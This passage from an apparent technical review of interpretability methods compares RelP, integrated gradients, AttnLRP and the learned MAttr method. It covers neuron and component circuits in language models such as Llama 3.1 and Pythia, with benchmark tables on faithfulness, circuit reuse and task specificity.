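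This comparison uses a version of integrated gradients that varies a hidden activation, not the network's input, from one value to the other. Arora and colleagues describe several ways to adapt integrated gradients to hidden activations and call conductance arguably the most principled. RelP's better results against one adaptation therefore don't show that it outperforms integrated gradients in general.

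They also extended RelP to the connections between neurons. The attribution from one neuron to another normally includes every route through the MLP layers between them. Detaching those layers leaves only the direct connection. This version found the most faithful sets of connections, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons.

For the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", RelP identified 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups and multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling any of five groups could change the top answer, but scaling the group for the general idea of a state could not. Across 50 similar questions,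 changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing such methods, gave RelP less of an advantage. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1 and scored how far faithfulness strays from 1 as the circuit grows. Lower is better:

| Method | Mean over five tasks |
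|---|---|
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the activations | 0.16 |
| Random order | 0.74 |

The paper describes RelP as the best-performing method, but its average ties with that of the ordinary gradient, which takes the same amount of computation. RelP outperformed every other method on only one task, a set of difficult science questions. The modified derivative thus made a large difference for neurons and little or none for connections between larger components.

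### Do the circuits describe the task?

A faithful circuit may still be a poor description of how a model does a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the same components recur across prompts and matter more for their own task than for others. They used RelP and a version of integrated gradients on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

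For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear for at least half of its prompts. Reuse is the share of a prompt's top components that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares two drops in accuracy on a task, one from disabling its own circuit and the other from disabling those of the other tasks:

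| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |

Circuits of heads and layers are stable but largely the same for every task, while neuron circuits are specific to their task but vary from prompt to prompt. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

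Neuron reuse is low partly because the circuits are large. The top 10% is 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per prompt, and if only a few hundred matter, most of them may be noise. But when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, reuse was still much lower for neurons than for larger components.

The two methods also rank components differently. Their scores for the same prompt had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined heads and layers and 16% of their combined neurons. By the same measure, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% when both came from integrated gradients. So the choice of method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does, and circuits with similar faithfulness can contain different components.

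Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, treat RelP's scores as hypotheses. They include a check with integrated gradients and then intervene on the highest-ranked neurons. To test whether the neurons are necessary, they replace their activations with averages and measure the loss of subject–verb agreement. To test whether the neurons are sufficient, they insert the activations from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number and measure how far the verb prediction shifts.

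Yao and colleagues applied this to saved versions of Pythia-1b from different points in its training. At 8,000 steps, about 42 neurons at the subject were together at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. At 18,000 steps, about 21 were enough, and 18 of these were still in the circuit at the end of training. This stability contrasts with the 4.5% reuse above, but Yao and colleagues averaged scores over 400 sentence pairs of the same form and looked at a fixed position. RelP may be more dependable for a uniform set of prompts than for a single prompt.

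### Learned attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking of components by gradient descent. Their method, MAttr, gives each component a score s, initially 0, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random number k of components to keep.
2. Find a constant c for which the weights α = σ(s + c) sum to k over all the components.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace each activation with α times its computed value plus 1 − α times its value on the patch prompt.
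4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

Because k varies, one ranking must work for circuits of every size. The scores do not divide up the output. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, because c falls by the same amount.

MAttr is still related to integrated gradients. When all the scores are 0, every component has the same α, which ranges from near 0 to near 1 as k varies. With plain gradient descent and many components, the expected first update therefore ranks components by integrated gradients, weighted by 6α(1 − α) along the path. Later updates depart from this ranking.

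Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared methods on twelve combinations of task and model from the same benchmark. The units were attention heads, MLP layers and the input, and the score was the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better:

| Method | Mean score | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference | 0.46 | 100 to 1,000 |
| RelP with fixed attention weights | 0.72 | 100 to 1,000 |
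| RelP with ordinary attention gradients | 0.85 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Activation patching, one component at a time | 1.15 | 63,000 to 144,000 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 100 to 1,000 |
| MAttr | 2.06 | 500 |

A random order scores about 0.25. RelP scores better than the plain gradient here but much worse than integrated gradients, whose score barely changed with 30 steps instead of ten.

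On the indirect-object task, RelP with fixed attention weights did no better than chance on GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Fixing the weights leaves out any effect that passes through queries and keys, and earlier work on GPT-2 Small found that some heads do this task by changing which words later heads attend to. With ordinary attention gradients, as in the original RelP experiments, the score for GPT-2 Small rose from 0.25 to 1.41, but the score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.11 to 0.41 and Qwen's stayed at chance. AttnLRP, which uses the half rule in attention, matched integrated gradients with a single backward pass per prompt, so RelP's low rank doesn't show that modified derivatives in general perform poorly.

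Activation patching, the standard that RelP is meant to predict, also scored below integrated gradients and AttnLRP. Accurate predictions of single interventions do not guarantee a good circuit, because components interact. MAttr alters many components at once during training, so it can account for some of these interactions. Without learning, it scored 1.33, so most of its lead comes from training.

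MAttr also benefits in this comparison from training on the same score difference that faithfulness measures. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. On neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, MAttr's mean faithfulness was 6.2, which suggests exaggeration more than resemblance to the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues therefore add a second score, compactness, which counts correct answers and gives more weight to small circuits. By that score, integrated gradients beat the standard version of MAttr on seven of eight neuron tasks and tied on the other, though a version of MAttr trained more often on small circuits did slightly better than they did on average. Arora, Acharya and colleagues did not test RelP on neurons, where its results on Llama 3.1 8B had been strongest.
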